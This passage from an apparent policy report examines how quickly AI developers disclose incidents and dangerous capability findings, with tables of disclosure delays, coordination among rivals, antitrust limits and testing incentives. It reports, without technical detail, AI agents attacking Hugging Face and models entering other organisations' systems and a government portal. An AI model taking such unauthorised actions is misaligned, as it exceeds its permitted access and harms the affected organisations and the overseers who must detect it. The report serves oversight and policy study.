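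A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted a law requiring it for serious incidents. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. A company that expected to hand over everything might be slower to ask for help, so a legal right of access would need a deadline for reporting incidents.

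### How long outsiders waited to hear

The next table compares disclosure delays for three sets of incidents. None was a threshold crossing, but the delays give some idea of how quickly information leaves a company when something goes wrong.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard | Delay from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; Wijk and colleagues reported on 26 August | 5 days to Hugging Face's disclosure, 46 to the outside report |
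| Access to Australia's Medicare portal, involving OpenAI | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models entering three organisations' systems | From April | By late July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In the Medicare case, at least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew, and it then took 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government.

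Anthropic's delay also seems to have happened mostly because it didn't notice the incidents. It found its three incidents only when it reviewed its past tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Better monitoring, perhaps with an embedded evaluator who could search the records, might have saved months, while a rule requiring companies to report within three days of learning about an incident would have saved little time.

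When a developer suspects that a model has crossed a threshold, it has usually run the test itself and knows the result immediately. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after reaching it, much faster than any of the incidents were reported. But outsiders can measure the delay only for crossings that a company eventually discloses, so a table like this would leave out any that were never announced.

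### When rivals do not know

If a company finds that a new training method has taken its model past a danger threshold and tells nobody outside, it can add safeguards to its own model, but a rival using a similar method will continue without them. For this reason, the *Coordinated Pausing* scheme had developers learn of one another's failed tests. If the rival is about three months behind, a 46-day delay, as long as the wait for the outside report on Hugging Face, would use up about half of the rival's time to prepare.

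The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that disclosure helps other companies. After it became public, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found incidents dating back to April. Irregular also notified its clients of problems in late July, so the news about OpenAI may not have been the only reason for the review. Amodei later wrote that every frontier developer should act as though it had suffered the attack itself, which rivals could do only because they knew about the attack.

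Rivals learned less from the Astra announcement because they could not run OpenAI's internal tests on their own models. Irregular could tell each client how that client's model compared with others on a common test, if its contracts allowed that. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would help them compare weaknesses in their safeguards. They would still need to agree on how serious a weakness must be to delay a release.

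Telling rivals that a model has reached a dangerous level could backfire, because it also tells them that the level is achievable, and a company that has fallen behind might speed up. A confidential warning that named the danger but not the method would reduce this risk.

### Reasons to keep a finding private

Security is a strong reason to withhold details. OpenAI and Irregular did not publish technical details of some of the flaws Astra had found, because the makers of the affected software needed time to fix them. Even from an announcement without details, thieves could learn which model is most worth stealing before its developer has finished protecting it. OpenAI took that risk on 7 August, when it announced its suspicion about Astra while still introducing stricter security controls.

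Competition law also limits what companies can do with a warning. The law firm Holland & Knight explained that US courts treat a simple agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its effect on the market, and that a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. The firm thought companies would be in a better position if they invested in safety research together but each set its own development timetable. An outside evaluator's warning would fit that advice if each developer decided for itself how to respond, but a developer could then ignore the warning.

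Companies also worry about false alarms. A standard such as "cannot rule out" will flag some harmless models by design, and the public might stop paying attention if a developer announced every suspicion. The developer could instead tell an evaluator immediately and allow, say, ten days for a second test before informing rivals. Waiting would make little sense if the first result suggested an immediate danger.

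The most serious objection to disclosure is that companies might test less. Suppose an optional test has a 20% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold. If it does, the company spends $50 million on safeguards but avoids $300 million in expected losses from a later disaster or recall. Ignoring the cost of the test, testing is worth an average of 0.2 × (300 − 50) = $50 million to the company. Suppose the company must also publish any crossing at once, and the publicity would cost it $400 million in delayed sales and lawsuits. The average value falls to 0.2 × (300 − 50 − 400) = −$30 million, so the company would do better not to run the test.

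The figures are invented, and this is an argument about incentives rather than an observed effect. OpenAI kept testing Astra after announcing its suspicion, even though further tests could only confirm or dispel it. But OpenAI made that announcement voluntarily, and a company under a strict duty to publish might behave differently.

Companies would have less incentive to avoid testing if they at first told only an evaluator about a bad result. If doing so cost the company $100 million instead of $400 million, the test in the example would again be worth running, because its average value would be 0.2 × (300 − 50 − 100) = $30 million. Required tests would also help, because a company could not skip a test to avoid a bad result. An embedded evaluator could keep a list of the tests each company had agreed to run, including those with reassuring results, and ask why one had been cancelled. The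 evaluator would need to see the list before testing began, because otherwise the company could later remove a test along with its result.
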